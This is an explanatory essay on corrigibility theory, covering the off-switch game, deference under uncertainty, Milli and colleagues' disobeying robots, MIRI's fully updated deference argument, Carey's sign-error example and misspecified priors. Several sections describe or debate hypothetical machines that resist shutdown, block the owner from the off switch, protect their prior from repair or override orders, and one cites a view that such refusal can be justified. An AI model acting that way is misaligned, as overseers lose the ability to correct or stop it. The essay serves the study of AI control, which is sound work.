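With separate error rates, we can see that a confident machine's choice to defer depends more on wrong refusals than on wrong approvals. For Neth's Robbie, G is 40.5 and L is 0.5. Suppose Harriet never refuses a good booking but approves half of the bad ones because she doesn't read the details. The left side is zero and the right side is 0.25, so Robbie still gains by asking her. Now suppose she catches every bad booking but wrongly refuses 2% of the good ones. The left side is 0.81 and the right side is 0.5, so he books without asking. Robbie would defer to the careless Harriet but not to the cautious one, even though the cautious one is far more reliable when a booking is bad.

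Wängberg and colleagues' five numbers are sufficient only if the human's chance of being right doesn't depend on how good or bad the action is, although the paper presents them as sufficient for any belief and any pattern of error. The condition is needed because the formula multiplies the chance of a correct decision by the average value. Suppose half of the good actions are worth 1 and half are worth 99, and she wrongly refuses all of the 1s and none of the 99s. She is right half of the time and the average value is 50, so the formula gives 25, but she preserves 49.5. Defining r₊ as the share of the expected gain that she preserves, and r₋ as the share of the expected loss that she prevents, fixes this. The comparison then holds for any belief and any pattern of error, including that of the noisily rational human.

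### Uncertainty is necessary but not sufficient

A machine that is certain of U has no incentive to defer to anyone who might make a mistake, as the previous calculations for a single value of U showed. Benavoli and colleagues extended this to a machine that learns from examples. In their game, the human first sends the machine a list of her choices between pairs of options. The machine starts with a probability distribution over whole utility functions and updates it using the list. It then compares a new option with the status quo and can implement the new option, do nothing, or let her decide.

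If the human is rational, deferring is always at least as good as the alternatives. If she is boundedly rational, meaning that her limited judgement leads her to err, a machine with no uncertainty about her utility never does best by deferring. This holds whether or not the machine is right about her utility, because the proof relies only on its having a single definite estimate. An uncertain machine may or may not defer, depending on a comparison like the ones above.

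Benavoli and colleagues also ran 1,000 simulations. In each, they drew a utility function at random, generated 30 noisy preferences from it, and gave these to four machines, each using a different method of inference. The machine that kept only its best estimate never deferred. The three that tracked their uncertainty deferred in some cases, and their decisions differed only slightly, even though two of them used fairly rough approximations. They conclude that approximate Bayesian inference is better than ignoring uncertainty.

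The simulations are good evidence that a machine needs some representation of uncertainty, but much weaker evidence about whether a machine with a bad prior will defer. The theory assumes the prior is common knowledge between the two players. Benavoli and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is unlikely to hold in practice and leave the effect of the choice of prior to future work.

The machine can also infer the wrong error rate. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, the same three researchers consider a rational person with two values that she can't fully compare. When forced to choose, she weighs them against each other, with weights that vary a little from one occasion to the next. A machine that assumes she has a single utility function interprets this variation as error. The apparent noise is proportional to the difference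 between the choice's worth on one value and its worth on the other. If clearing out the newspapers is worth +10 to the owner for tidiness and −8 for sentiment, the difference is 18. If it were worth +10 and +8, the difference would be 2 and the apparent noise would be one-ninth as large.

A machine that interprets her this way will give less weight to her answers on questions where her values conflict. The paper proposes letting her say that she can't compare the options, and proves that the machine then never has a clear reason to bypass a rational person.

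### When the prior is wrong

With a perfectly reliable human, a badly wrong prior did no harm as long as it left some doubt about whether the action was good. Human error removes that protection. Suppose that bookings of this kind are really worth between −40 and 60 to Harriet, with every value equally likely, and that she gives the wrong answer 5% of the time. Deferring to her yields

0.95 × 18 − 0.05 × 8 = 16.7

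A Robbie with the correct prior has a limit of 31%, so he asks. A Robbie who believes that the range is −10 to 90 has a limit of 1.2%, so he books at once. He calculates that Harriet will get 40 on average if he books at once and 38.45 if he asks first, so he expects to leave her 1.55 better off by not asking. She actually gets only 10 on average, which is 6.7 less than if he had asked.

Both beliefs span 100 points, but Robbie's range sits 30 points too high, which leaves him with too little doubt about whether Harriet wants the hotel. His prior also rules out losses of more than 10, which is a separate problem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warned designers that a machine with too much confidence in its evaluations will be hard to correct, and that one with too little will be ineffective. In this example, too little confidence does less harm. If the true range were −10 to 90 and Robbie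 believed it was −40 to 60, he would ask when he should have booked, and Harriet would lose 1.55.

One reply is that a machine shouldn't always defer to someone who makes mistakes. A referee raised this with Neth, and Milli and colleagues had already argued for it. The example of the toddler's car shows that this reply is correct, within limits. If Robbie's belief about the second hotel is accurate, requiring him to ask before booking would make Harriet slightly worse off on average.

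But the reply depends on the prior being reasonable, and Neth argues that this defeats the purpose of the off-switch game. The game was attractive because a reward function that captures what people want is very hard to write down, and a machine that always defers would make mistakes in it less dangerous. If people can err, the designers need a good prior over what people want, and Neth sees no reason to think this is any easier to write down than a good reward function. He also doesn't accept that the failures would be too rare to worry about, since misleading answers are common and a single unwanted action could be irreversible.

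Robbie can't find the mistake by examining his own beliefs, because he calculates the value of asking Harriet with the same prior that is wrong about her. If he thought his 90% was too high, he would already have lowered it. Forecasters have a similar problem. A forecaster is well calibrated if, over the long run, it rains on 30% of the days for which she gives a 30% chance of rain. Dawid proved in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* that a forecaster who consistently follows the rules of probability must expect to be well calibrated. In Oakes's (1985) restatement, the forecaster gives this a probability of one under her own initial prior. Forecasters with bad priors expect this too, so the expectation is no evidence that a prior is good. Oakes also proved that no prior is self-calibrating in Dawid's sense, which means roughly that no prior is guaranteed to match the frequencies whatever happens.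 These theorems are about long series of forecasts with feedback. Robbie is in a worse position than the forecaster because he has one decision and no feedback.

The wrong prior also distorts how Robbie would interpret Harriet's objections. If Harriet errs 5% of the time, he would think a refusal had a 32% chance of being a mistake, when the true chance is 7%. He would estimate that booking the hotel after her refusal was worth +11 to her, when it would actually be worth −16.

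Robbie's prior implies that Harriet would refuse 14% of such bookings, but she would actually refuse 41%. Anyone who tallied her answers would notice the error within a few dozen bookings. However, Robbie books without asking her, so there are no answers to tally.

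## Does deference last as the machine learns?

A machine that hears from its owner every day gets the feedback that Robbie lacks, so its beliefs about what she wants should improve. But its incentive to defer comes from its uncertainty, which shrinks as it learns.

This can happen quickly. In the bell-curve example, a machine that expected an action to be worth 1, with a standard deviation of 1, gained 0.054 by deferring to a person whose judgement had an error of s = 0.5. Suppose the machine first sees one such judgement, and it is exactly 1. The machine's estimate stays at 1, but its standard deviation falls to 0.45. For deferring to a second judgement of the same quality, Δ is −0.029, so the machine acts without asking. The person's judgement is as good as before, but the machine has already learned most of what she could tell it.

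### Orders a robot can refuse

Milli and colleagues studied the long-run version of this problem, with orders instead of an off switch. At each step the human orders an action, and the robot then does whatever it judges best. The human knows θ, the weights in the reward function, but the robot has to learn them from her orders, some of which may be mistakes. Each step is independent of the last, so the robot's actions never affect which situations come up later and it has no reason to experiment.

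This robot does not commit to anything in advance, so it is closer to the agent in Good's theorem than to a machine that defers in the off-switch game.

The paper tracks how likely the robot is to obey, and also its *autonomy advantage*, which is the extra reward it expects to earn by using its own judgement. The paper's symbol for this advantage is Δ, but A avoids confusion with the incentive to defer:

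A = E[reward of the robot's action − reward of the ordered action]

A robot that follows every order has an A of zero. A can therefore be positive only if the robot sometimes disobeys.

The best robot acts on the average of θ under its posterior (Theorem 1). The reward is a sum of features weighted by θ, so an action's expected reward is its reward under the average weights. The best robot's A is never negative, because the robot could always have followed the order. A is zero only if the robot's best action is always the one the human ordered.

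By Theorem 2, if the robot's estimate of θ converges on the truth, A rises to its maximum, which is the average amount the human loses through her own mistakes. The robot's rate of obedience approaches the rate at which her orders are optimal, so if she gives the best order 70% of the time, the robot ends up obeying her 70% of the time.

By Theorem 3, the best robot obeys every order if and only if the human is rational. If she is rational and the robot knows it, then after each order the robot discards every θ that would make any of her orders a mistake. Every θ that remains makes her latest order the best action, so the average θ does too, and the robot obeys. Conversely, if the robot always obeys, A is zero at every step. By Theorem 2, A approaches the most that anyone could gain by correcting her, so that gain is also zero and she has no mistakes to correct. This second half needs a prior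 that gives some weight to the true θ, a condition that appears in the proof but not in the theorem.

The newspaper example can show how fast obedience falls. Suppose a new pile appears every morning, and the owner either always wants old papers gone or always wants to keep them. The values are still +5 and −15, and the robot again starts 80% sure she wants them gone. It knows she gives the wrong order one day in ten.

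On the first day, the robot does whatever she orders. Suppose she orders it to recycle that day's pile and to leave the next one alone. The two orders cancel out, and the robot is again 80% sure that she wants the papers recycled. Recycling is then worth +1 on average, so on the second day it recycles the papers against her order. Overall, it obeys 100% of her orders on the first day, 91% on the second, and eventually 90%, which is how often her orders are right. If she does want the papers gone, the robot eventually gains her 5 points on each day that she gives the wrong order, or 0.5 a day on average.

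Obedience falls this fast because the robot has only two objectives to choose between. Milli and colleagues simulated a harder problem with 10 actions and 10 features. In each run they drew the weights in θ from a bell curve and new features for every action at every step. They set β to 2, which makes the human about 2.7 times as likely to order an action as to order one worth two points less. The robot used the maximum-likelihood estimate of θ, the value that makes the human's past orders most probable.

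The robot earned more than a blindly obedient one would have, and A eventually reached its maximum. Obedience fell until the robot followed only optimal orders. When the human was more erratic, A rose more slowly because her orders carried less information, but A ended up higher because she made more mistakes for the robot to correct.

In these runs the robot had the right features and the right kind of human model. A robot missing some of those features could do worse than one that blindly obeys, and a wrong β can change what the posterior-mean robot does. Milli and colleagues warn that the advantage of autonomy can easily become a loss.

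Designers can make a robot more obedient early on. If any robot of this type would follow the human's first order, the maximum-likelihood robot will too, as long as its designers cap the size of its estimated weights. The posterior-mean robot may not, because a strong prior can outweigh a single order. Designers can also have the robot obey blindly for a fixed number of rounds, or with a probability that shrinks to zero. A still reaches its maximum in both cases, so these methods only delay disobedience.

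### A machine that expects to learn

In Milli and colleagues' model, the robot can ignore orders and nobody can turn it off. If the human could turn it off, a robot that expects to learn would have a reason to prevent that before it had learned anything.

*Problem of fully updated deference*, an article in the online encyclopedia Arbital, makes this argument. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), an Astral Codex Ten blog post about the dispute, describes the article as a response by Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), to Russell's group at Berkeley.

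The article begins with the case for deference. Suppose a machine looks after an estate and believes that the owner wants one of three equally likely gardens: vegetables, roses or a lawn. Planting the right garden well is worth 100 to her, and planting the wrong one is worth nothing. The machine starts on the vegetables, and she walks towards the off switch. It concludes that she doesn't want vegetables, which leaves roses and a lawn at 50% each.

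If it switches to either one, it expects to score 50, and a half-and-half garden would also score 50. If it lets her turn it off, she will plant the right garden herself. She is a worse gardener, so this is worth only 60, but 60 is still the best of these options. In general, the machine accepts being switched off if

½U₂(u) + ½U₃(u) < ½U₂(v₂) + ½U₃(v₃)

where U₂ and U₃ are the two remaining objectives, u is the best compromise the machine can achieve, and v₂ and v₃ are what the human would achieve on her own if she had each objective. The machine can think her much less capable than itself and still defer, because she knows what to aim for. The case gets stronger with more candidates. If 100 gardens were equally likely, a guess would score only 1 on average.

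But the machine can also prevent her from reaching the switch, find out whether she wants roses or a lawn, and then plant the right one, which is worth 100. If it plants the right garden with probability q, its expected score is 100q, so when q is above 60%, this is better than letting her turn it off.

Once the machine has learned what it can, it has no further reason to defer. More troubling, according to Arbital, the machine can foresee this. If it knows it will eventually be able to plant the garden the human wants, it has a reason to stop the human from switching it off now, even though it does not yet know which garden that is.

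This is a version of the caveat that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues attached to the off-switch game, about machines with sources of information besides the human. The formulas for G and L show when such a machine would gain by disabling its switch. Suppose that learning the true value of U costs c in time and effort. Disabling the switch and learning first is then worth G − c, because the machine will act only if U turns out to be positive. Deferring to a human who errs at rate ε is worth (1 − ε)G − εL. Disabling the switch is better than deferring if

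c < ε(G + L)

If the human is perfectly reliable, the right side is zero, so the machine gains nothing by learning elsewhere. But suppose Harriet is wrong 5% of the time about the first hotel, for which G was 18 and L was 8. If Robbie has only his original three options, he asks her. If he could also learn exactly what she wanted from her old travel diaries, he would do that instead at any cost below 1.3.

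In the estate example, the machine resists being turned off even if the owner makes no mistakes about what she wants, because turning it off would also deprive her of a better gardener. The off-switch game ends after one decision, so it leaves out what the machine could do for her later.

### Making the uncertainty permanent

Arbital argues that if learning ends deference, designers can't solve the problem by building a machine that expects never to learn what its owner wants, because deference and learning both depend on the owner's behaviour reflecting her wishes. The machine let the owner turn it off because it expected her to plant roses if she wanted roses and a lawn if she wanted a lawn. If she does behave this way, the machine can learn her wishes by watching her.

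Suppose instead that she would plant the same mixed garden either way. Watching her would then reveal nothing about what she wants, but the machine could plant that garden better than she could. And if the machine thought that her behaviour had no connection with what she wanted, it would have no reason to defer to her and would pursue the average of the candidate objectives.

The forum post *utility uncertainty vs expected information gain* similarly argues that a machine is cautious because it expects to gain information about its objective, not because of the uncertainty itself. The post measures the expected gain by how much the machine's beliefs are likely to change over the next few steps, and cites a theorem that this quantity falls to zero.

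With a finite list of objectives, the gain has to run out. The newspaper robot's prior of 80% and 20% contains about 0.72 bits of uncertainty, so the robot can't expect to gain more than that about the owner's objective, however long it runs. Much of that information may not affect what it does, just as learning more about Harriet's tastes would not have changed Robbie's decision about a hotel he was sure she would accept.

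The obvious fix is to build a machine that doubts its own prior. When its owner reaches for the off switch, it would infer that its way of learning about her is flawed, and that it will still be wrong after studying all the evidence. Arbital points out that this is hard to arrange, because if the machine treats her reaching for the switch as evidence, it will update its beliefs and then regard them as the best available guide. Arbital leaves this as an open problem.

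### Proposing to stay on

Russell's most direct reply, which Astral Codex Ten quotes, applies the off-switch theorem to the extra option of staying on and gathering evidence. This is an action like any other, so if the machine isn't sure that the human would approve, it should propose the action and let her decide. Russell sees no problem with the machine staying on if that is guaranteed to be harmless. In practice, the machine might be using scarce resources or blocking the train tracks, and then it would have a reason to ask.

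This is correct if the human is certain to decide rightly. The estate machine, however, expects staying on to be worth 100 to the owner and being turned off to be worth 60. It doesn't know whether she wants roses or a lawn, but the difference is +40 either way, so the expected loss from staying on, L, is zero. A machine in this position is at best indifferent about asking, and if it thinks there is even a slight chance of her turning it off by mistake, it does better not to ask.

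Russell also objected that the argument assumes a machine that is completely certain of a very bad objective, which could happen only if its designers had given every other objective a probability of zero. Yudkowsky replied that the machine can stop exploring while it is still very uncertain, because it stops once it no longer expects to find evidence worth the effort of looking. His reply fits the mathematics better, because under Good's theorem, evidence has value only if it might change a decision.

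However, the machine's caution may delay that point for a long time. A machine with a billion years of useful work ahead of it would lose only a millionth of that time by spending a thousand years learning one more fact about human preferences. That would be worthwhile if the fact had more than a one-in-a-million chance of doubling the value of everything afterwards. A patient machine with a good model of its own ignorance would therefore keep consulting people for a long time, at least about decisions it couldn't reverse.

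People can also continue to know things that a more capable machine does not. Parents know far more than a small child, but they stop what they are doing when the child cries, because the child knows where it hurts. They treat the crying as evidence of pain, but they still decide whether the child gets vaccinated, even though the injection hurts. Similarly, a machine would keep listening to its owner about anything that only she could observe. Her reports would influence what it did, but they would not give her authority over its off switch.

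### When refusing is the right thing to do

Some defenders of assistance games accept that deference will end and don't see this as a flaw. Parents who care only about their toddler's welfare shouldn't leave for ever because he tells them to in a rage. Similarly, a machine that knows what its owner wants and how to get it for her shouldn't defer when she tries to turn it off by mistake. In the estate example, if the machine ignores her, the owner gets a garden worth 100 instead of one worth 60.

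A commenter on *utility uncertainty vs expected information gain* calls such a machine "aligned but not corrigible". It would prevent people from shutting it down, which the commenter thinks would be fine as long as its beliefs were sound. It wouldn't have to know everything. A household robot that never works out the ideal cleaning schedule is still useful if it cleans the house fairly regularly.

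On this view, an assistance game precisely describes the kind of helper people would want, but not how to build one. It also doesn't supply the set of possible objectives or the model of human behaviour, both of which have to be right. How much this matters depends on how accurate they need to be. People give so much evidence that they don't want to be killed that a machine with a slightly wrong model of their behaviour would probably still learn this. A model that relies only on what people do to reach their goals might be much less reliable about outcomes that nobody has tried to bring about.

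But people wanted corrigibility mainly as protection against getting these things wrong. If they were confident that the machine had learned the right objective, they would hardly need an off switch. Yudkowsky makes this point in Astral Codex Ten. He grants that a rule for learning human preferences is almost certainly much simpler than a full description of them, and that a perfect rule would produce a machine that could safely run things unsupervised. But that machine still wouldn't let anyone shut it down, and neither would one built from a slightly faulty version of the rule.

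The machine would also resist repairs to its prior. Arbital notes that a machine has the same reason to protect its prior as an ordinary machine has to protect a fixed goal. Suppose the estate machine's designers realise that they should have included a wildflower meadow among the possibilities in its prior. The machine believes she wants either roses or a lawn, so it expects that a version of itself that might plant a meadow would serve her worse. It would therefore try to stop the designers from making the change.

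### Where the learning ends up

Suppose the machine judges that switching it off would be bad for its owner. If its candidate objectives include her true one and it models her behaviour correctly, that judgement is probably right. Any error would be an ordinary factual mistake, which better reasoning and more evidence should correct, so greater capability would help. This is a serious defence of uncertainty about objectives, because the machine would resist only when resisting is likely to serve her.

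The defence fails if the error is in the prior. A machine can correct only the mistakes it can detect, and it uses its prior to detect them. If the estate machine starts by assigning zero probability to her wanting a meadow, no amount of evidence will raise that probability.

In *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* (2022), Yudkowsky and the alignment researcher Rohin Shah nearly agree on this. Yudkowsky accepts that a machine can maximise expected utility while holding a prior over utility functions and updating it on evidence, but he considers this hard for other reasons. Shah had taken him to mean that the approach was incompatible with expected utility theory. He now understands Yudkowsky's worry to be that there is no plausible way to give a superintelligent machine the right target, even if that target is a process for learning what to optimise.

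Shah and Yudkowsky still disagree about how likely failure is. Shah often agrees that safety can't be guaranteed without solving a given problem, but he doesn't conclude that people will almost certainly die if nobody solves it. Yudkowsky compares the task to launching a new rocket design, which will probably explode unless its engineers have got everything right. He stresses that a failure with a sufficiently powerful machine would leave nobody to try again.

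Yudkowsky and Russell disagree in a similar way. Russell considers a prior that excludes the true objective but includes one so similar that a machine maximising it would give people 99.9% of the value they could have had. He thinks this would probably be much better than anything they could achieve unaided. Yudkowsky expects that any learning rule people now know how to write down would settle on an objective much further from the true one, and that a powerful machine maximising that objective would destroy everything people value. Neither calculates how large the error would be.

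The dispute is therefore about whether the machine's way of learning human values would reach the right answer given unlimited evidence. Many alignment researchers expect such a learning method to be very hard to build, and they hoped that a machine willing to accept correction would make it unnecessary. Fully updated deference is a good argument that uncertainty alone won't remove the need for one. It doesn't prove that the learning must go wrong, and it has less force while machines are still far from having learned all they can. Research on how people make decisions might also improve fast enough to keep the machines' priors adequate for their capabilities at each stage.

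The newspaper owner can't tell from her robot's obedience whether it has learned correctly. After a few months, the robot recycles every pile, although one day in ten she orders it not to. If those orders are slips, as the robot assumes, its disobedience gains her half a point a day. But suppose she never slips, and on those days the pile contains an issue she wants to keep. The robot's prior assigns no probability to an owner whose wishes vary with what is in the pile, so it still treats her orders as slips and recycles the papers. It obeys her 90% of the time in both cases, but in the second she loses 1.5 points a day from its disobedience.

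## What happens when the prior leaves out the true objective?

The newspaper robot recycled issues that its owner wanted because its prior included only two possible objectives for her, and both were wrong. Observing more of her orders didn't help. It would have helped if the robot's designers had included her true objective in the prior, even with a very low probability.

### Unlikely and impossible objectives

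Suppose the owner wants old papers gone unless the pile contains a local newsletter, which comes out every tenth day. The designers allow for this objective but give it a prior probability of one in a million. The robot can see what is in the pile, and it still assumes that any owner gives the wrong order one day in ten.

On ordinary days she orders the robot to recycle the pile. This soon rules out an owner who always wants to keep her papers, but someone who wants only the newsletter and someone who wants nothing kept would both give that order. On newsletter days she orders the robot to leave the pile alone. Someone who wants the newsletter would do this nine times in ten, and someone who wants nothing kept would do it one time in ten, by mistake. Each of these orders therefore multiplies the odds that she wants the newsletter by nine:

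| Orders to leave the newsletter | Probability that she wants it, from a prior of one in a million | The same, from a prior of zero |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% | 0 |
| 3 | 0.07% | 0 |
| 5 | 5.6% | 0 |
| 6 | 35% | 0 |
| 8 | 98% | 0 |

She loses 15 points when the robot recycles a newsletter she wants and gains 5 when it recycles one she doesn't, so the robot leaves the pile alone once the probability that she wants the newsletters passes 25%. This happens at the sixth order, so she loses five newsletters and keeps nearly all the later ones. With a prior of zero, she loses every newsletter for as long as the robot runs, because multiplying zero by nine still gives zero.

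A much lower starting probability makes little difference, as long as it isn't zero. A prior of one in a billion would mean only three more newsletters for her. MIRI's *Embedded World-Models* gives a general form of this result. A predictor's log score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to everything that actually happened. If a hypothesis has prior probability p, the machine's log score can fall below the hypothesis's by at most log(1/p). For a prior of one in a million, the gap is at most about 20 bits, however long the machine runs, but for a prior of zero it can grow without limit. The assumption that the truth has nonzero prior probability is called *realizability*, or in game theory a *grain of truth*.

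Leaving the true objective out of the prior doesn't always cause harm. In the off-switch game, the robot still asked the owner who meant her papers for a neighbour, because a wrong hypothesis gave it enough reason to ask. The danger comes when the machine's action is good under every objective it considers.

### A sign error

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) presents a small game in which a programming mistake has this effect. As in Milli and colleagues' model, the human gives an order and the machine then does what it judges best. It can take a safe action, with a reward of 1, or a risky one, with a reward of 2 − 52θ. Only the human knows θ, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the risky action's reward is either 2 or −50.

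A machine that works properly will follow the human's orders. It assumes that she chooses at random less than 1% of the time, so an order to play safe is strong evidence that θ is 1.

In 10% of cases, however, the machine has a plus sign where the minus sign should be, and calculates the value of the risky action as 2 + 52θ. This faulty machine has the correct prior over θ and is as uncertain about it as the working one. But it calculates that the risky action is worth either 2 or 54, both more than 1, so it takes that action whatever the human tells it.

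If the human gives the best possible orders, the game turns out like this:

| Machine | θ | Probability | Payoff | Contribution to expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working | 0 | 45% | 2 | 0.90 |
| Working | 1 | 45% | 1 | 0.45 |
| Faulty | 0 | 5% | 2 | 0.10 |
| Faulty | 1 | 5% | −50 | −2.50 |

The total is −1.05. Carey's argument is quicker and covers every way the human could give orders. No outcome is worth more than 2, so the other 95% of cases can add at most 1.9. That doesn't make up for the −2.5, so she would do better never to turn the machine on.

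Carey then adds a shutdown instruction. After the machine has set out on the risky path, but before the payoff arrives, the human can tell it to shut down, which is worth 0. The faulty machine expects either 2 or 54 from carrying on, so it carries on. The working machine gains nothing from the new option either, since playing safe already pays 1. Every number in the table stays the same. (Carey's later games give the machine a hard-coded override, which changes the result.)

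The faulty machine's behaviour follows from the earlier formula for the incentive to defer, Δ. Compared with the safe action, the risky action is actually worth either +1 or −51. The faulty machine thinks it is worth either +1 or +53, so its expected loss, L, is zero. It also allows for a small chance of human error, which makes Δ negative. The machine is very uncertain about how much good the risky action will do, but it is certain that the action will do some.

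Carey traces the failure to an assumption in Milli and colleagues' first theorem. The theorem guarantees that the best robot's departures from orders never leave the human worse off on average, but only if the robot has a correct posterior over θ, which a machine with the wrong reward formula lacks. He says the same about Theorem 1 of the off-switch paper, but that theorem holds for any belief. It requires instead that the human never errs, and deferring is strictly better only if the machine thinks its action might do harm. Neither condition holds for Carey's faulty machine.

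He adds that an incorrect prior would cause the same trouble "with trivial modification". For example, a machine could have the right formula, 2 − 52θ, but a prior that gives θ = 1 a probability of zero. It would then be certain that the risky action is worth 2, and would take it against orders. If θ is actually 1, the human loses 50.

Now suppose the prior gives θ = 1 a probability of 1 in 10,000, and the machine thinks the human gives the wrong order one time in 200. An order to play safe is 199 times as likely if θ is 1 as if it is 0. This one order raises the probability that θ is 1 to almost 2%, which lowers the value of the risky action to 0.99, so the machine plays safe.

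### Orders that no objective explains

Carey's faulty machine can only treat the human's order to play safe as a slip, because under its formula playing safe is the worse choice whether θ is 0 or 1. The slip is equally likely in both cases, so the order doesn't change the machine's estimate of θ.

Milli and colleagues proved a lemma that covers such cases. Their robot estimates θ and then takes the action that is best under its estimate. If the ordered action isn't best under any θ the robot considers, the robot will never follow that order, even if it is the first one it hears or the human keeps repeating it.

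Their example has two features and three actions, with feature values of (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1). The third action is best if the weights on the two features sum to more than zero, and the first is best if they sum to less than zero. If they sum to exactly zero, all three actions tie. No choice of weights makes the middle action better than both of the others.

The same thing can happen with the newspapers. Suppose the robot's features are floor space and fire safety, and it can leave the pile, clear half of it or clear all of it. Clearing half falls exactly between the other two on both features, so its feature values are (0, 0). If the owner orders the robot to clear only half because the other half contains family obituaries, the robot will still clear everything or nothing.

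A third feature, equal to 1 if the obituaries survive and 0 if they don't, would fix this. If the owner's weights are 1 for floor space, 1 for fire safety and 5 for the obituaries, then leaving the pile scores 3, clearing half scores 5 and clearing everything scores 2. These weights explain the order, so the robot can learn to follow it.

A machine without the right feature may also learn something false from the order. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, give the example of a robot arm carrying a cup of coffee. The only feature in the arm's model of what a person might want was the cup's distance from the table. When a person pushed the arm to keep the cup upright, a standard learning method interpreted the pushes as a preference about that distance. It kept adjusting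 the weight on the feature, and the arm's path began to oscillate. Bobu and colleagues point out that keeping track of uncertainty doesn't prevent this, because the robot estimates which of its hypotheses is correct without checking whether any of them is.

### Missing features and extra features

Milli and colleagues measured the effect of wrong features in simulation. They used the same set-up as before but changed the number of features in the robot's model. Some models lacked features the human cared about, and others had extra features that didn't matter to her.

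The robots whose models were missing features obeyed less than they would have with the right model. Their autonomy advantage, A, could become negative, which means the human would have done better with a robot that blindly obeyed.

A short calculation, which is not in the paper, shows how large the loss can be. Suppose the human cares equally about ten features and the robot's model includes only five of them. The features vary independently in this set-up, so with enough orders the robot can learn the correct relative weights for those five. It then chooses the action that scores best on them, ignoring the other five, and earns √(5/10), or about 71%, of the reward that a perfectly informed robot could earn. If following the human's orders would earn 80%, the robot makes her worse off by disobeying, even though the weights it has learned are correct.

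The robots with extra features obeyed more than they would have with the right model. An extra feature gives the robot another possible explanation for an order that looks like a mistake, so the robot is more likely to treat the order as correct. As orders accumulate, it learns that the extra features have weights of zero. The value of A stayed positive and still reached its maximum. Milli and colleagues conclude that designers should err on the side of including too many features.

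### Certain of the wrong objective

A machine whose prior leaves out the true objective usually still becomes confident in a wrong one. The newspaper robot, for example, considers only two kinds of owner and starts with odds of four to one that its owner always wants old papers gone. In ten days she orders it to recycle nine times and to leave the pile once. Each order changes the odds by a factor of nine, and the order to leave the pile cancels one of the others. The odds become 4 × 9⁸ to one, or about 172 million to one, so the robot is practically certain of an objective she doesn't have.

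Bayes' rule compares hypotheses only with one another. Even if all of them are wrong, their probabilities must add up to one, and the hypothesis that predicts best ends up with nearly all of the probability. *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) proves a general version of this for independent observations. Under certain conditions, the posterior concentrates near the hypothesis in the prior's support with the smallest *Kullback–Leibler divergence* from the truth. This divergence is the average amount by which the truth predicts each observation better than the hypothesis does, measured in log probability.

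The machine observes the human's behaviour, so it comes to favour the hypothesis that best predicts what she does, which may not be the one that serves her best. The newspaper robot expects an order to recycle on 90% of days, which is how often she gives one. Someone who checked its forecasts would find nothing wrong unless they also looked at what was in the pile on the other 10% of days.

There may also be no single best hypothesis. *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* (Berk, 1966) showed that the posterior ends up confined to a set that can contain several hypotheses, and gave an example in which it never converges within that set.

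Yang and Zhu (2018), in *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, illustrate this with a fair coin. The statistician considers only two hypotheses, that it lands heads 40% or 60% of the time, which are equally wrong, and starts by giving each a probability of one half. Every head multiplies the odds in favour of the 60% hypothesis by 1.5, and every tail divides them by 1.5. If 1,000 tosses give 510 heads and 490 tails, the odds are 1.5²⁰ to one, or about 3,300 to one. A fair coin will very often produce a gap of at least 20 between heads and tails in 1,000 tosses.

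More tosses make her more certain, although they contain no information in favour of either hypothesis. Yang and Zhu calculated how often she would end up with a moderate belief, one between 1% and 99%:

| Number of tosses | Chance of a moderate belief |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 27.2% |
| 10,000 | 8.8% |
| 100,000 | 2.8% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9% |

If she keeps tossing, the lead will alternate between heads and tails forever, so she will be almost certain of one hypothesis for a long time and later almost certain of the other.

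It helps if one hypothesis is closer to the truth, but it may take a lot of data. When Yang and Zhu replaced the 40% hypothesis with 42%, the better hypothesis was sure to win eventually, but they write that the method "becomes overconfident before it becomes reliable". After 1,000 tosses, the worse hypothesis still had a probability above 99% in 14.8% of data sets.

This matters because a machine's incentive to defer depends on how sure it is, whether or not that confidence is justified. With the usual payoffs of +5 and −15, a robot that put the odds at 3,300 to one that its owner wanted her papers recycled would defer to her only if she gave fewer than about one wrong answer in 1,100.

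### Would a broader prior help?

The natural response is to give the machine a prior broad enough to include every possible objective. The toy models partly support this. The newspaper owner lost only a few newsletters when the robot assigned her true objective a probability of one in a million, and Milli and colleagues' robots did well when their models included unnecessary features.

A broader prior could even have protected the human from Carey's sign error. Suppose the machine had assigned a probability of 1 in 100 to θ = −1 and split the rest evenly between 0 and 1. By the faulty formula, the risky action is worth 2 − 52 = −50 if θ is −1, so an order to play safe would make sense in that case. If the machine again assumes that one order in 200 is wrong, this order raises the probability that θ is −1 to about 67%. The expected value of the risky action falls from about +27 to −24, and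 the machine plays safe. Its belief about θ would be wrong, but it would do what the human wanted, and the game would be worth +1.5 to her instead of −1.05. A prior probability of 1 in 10,000 would be too low, because the order would raise it only to about 2% and the faulty machine would still expect about 26 from the risky action.

The rescue works only because the prior happens to include a value that compensates for the mistake, and gives it enough weight. Carey replies that a machine would have to be uncertain about everything that could possibly matter to be corrigible in general, and that Bayesian reasoning over all possible worlds and value functions is "quite intractable". Designers would have to use approximations that were free of bugs and that let the machine learn whatever turned out to be important in every future situation where its values might be wrong. The proposal therefore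 depends on designers avoiding many mistakes, even though an off switch is supposed to work when they have made one.

In a related argument, MIRI says that a machine is smaller than the world it is part of, so it can't hold an exact model of every way the world could be. The Solomonoff prior, which covers every prediction that a computer program could make, is about as broad as a prior can get, but an agent that used it would have to be far bigger than its environment. Even that agent would be guaranteed only to predict well. The known proofs that it would also act well assume that the truth is in its prior. Without that assumption, it may be badly wrong about things it can't observe directly, such as what a person wants.

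Extra features can also do more harm than they did in Milli and colleagues' simulations. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained reward models on tens of thousands of comparisons between pairs of simulated robot movements. One task was to move the end of a robot arm to a target. The learned reward was higher for the better movement in 96.6% of new comparisons, but a robot trained to maximise it reached the target only 10% of the time, compared with 83% for one trained on the true reward. Instead, it folded its arm and spun. Removing irrelevant features, such as joint angles and speeds, greatly improved performance, and the robot did worse the more of them Tien and colleagues left in.

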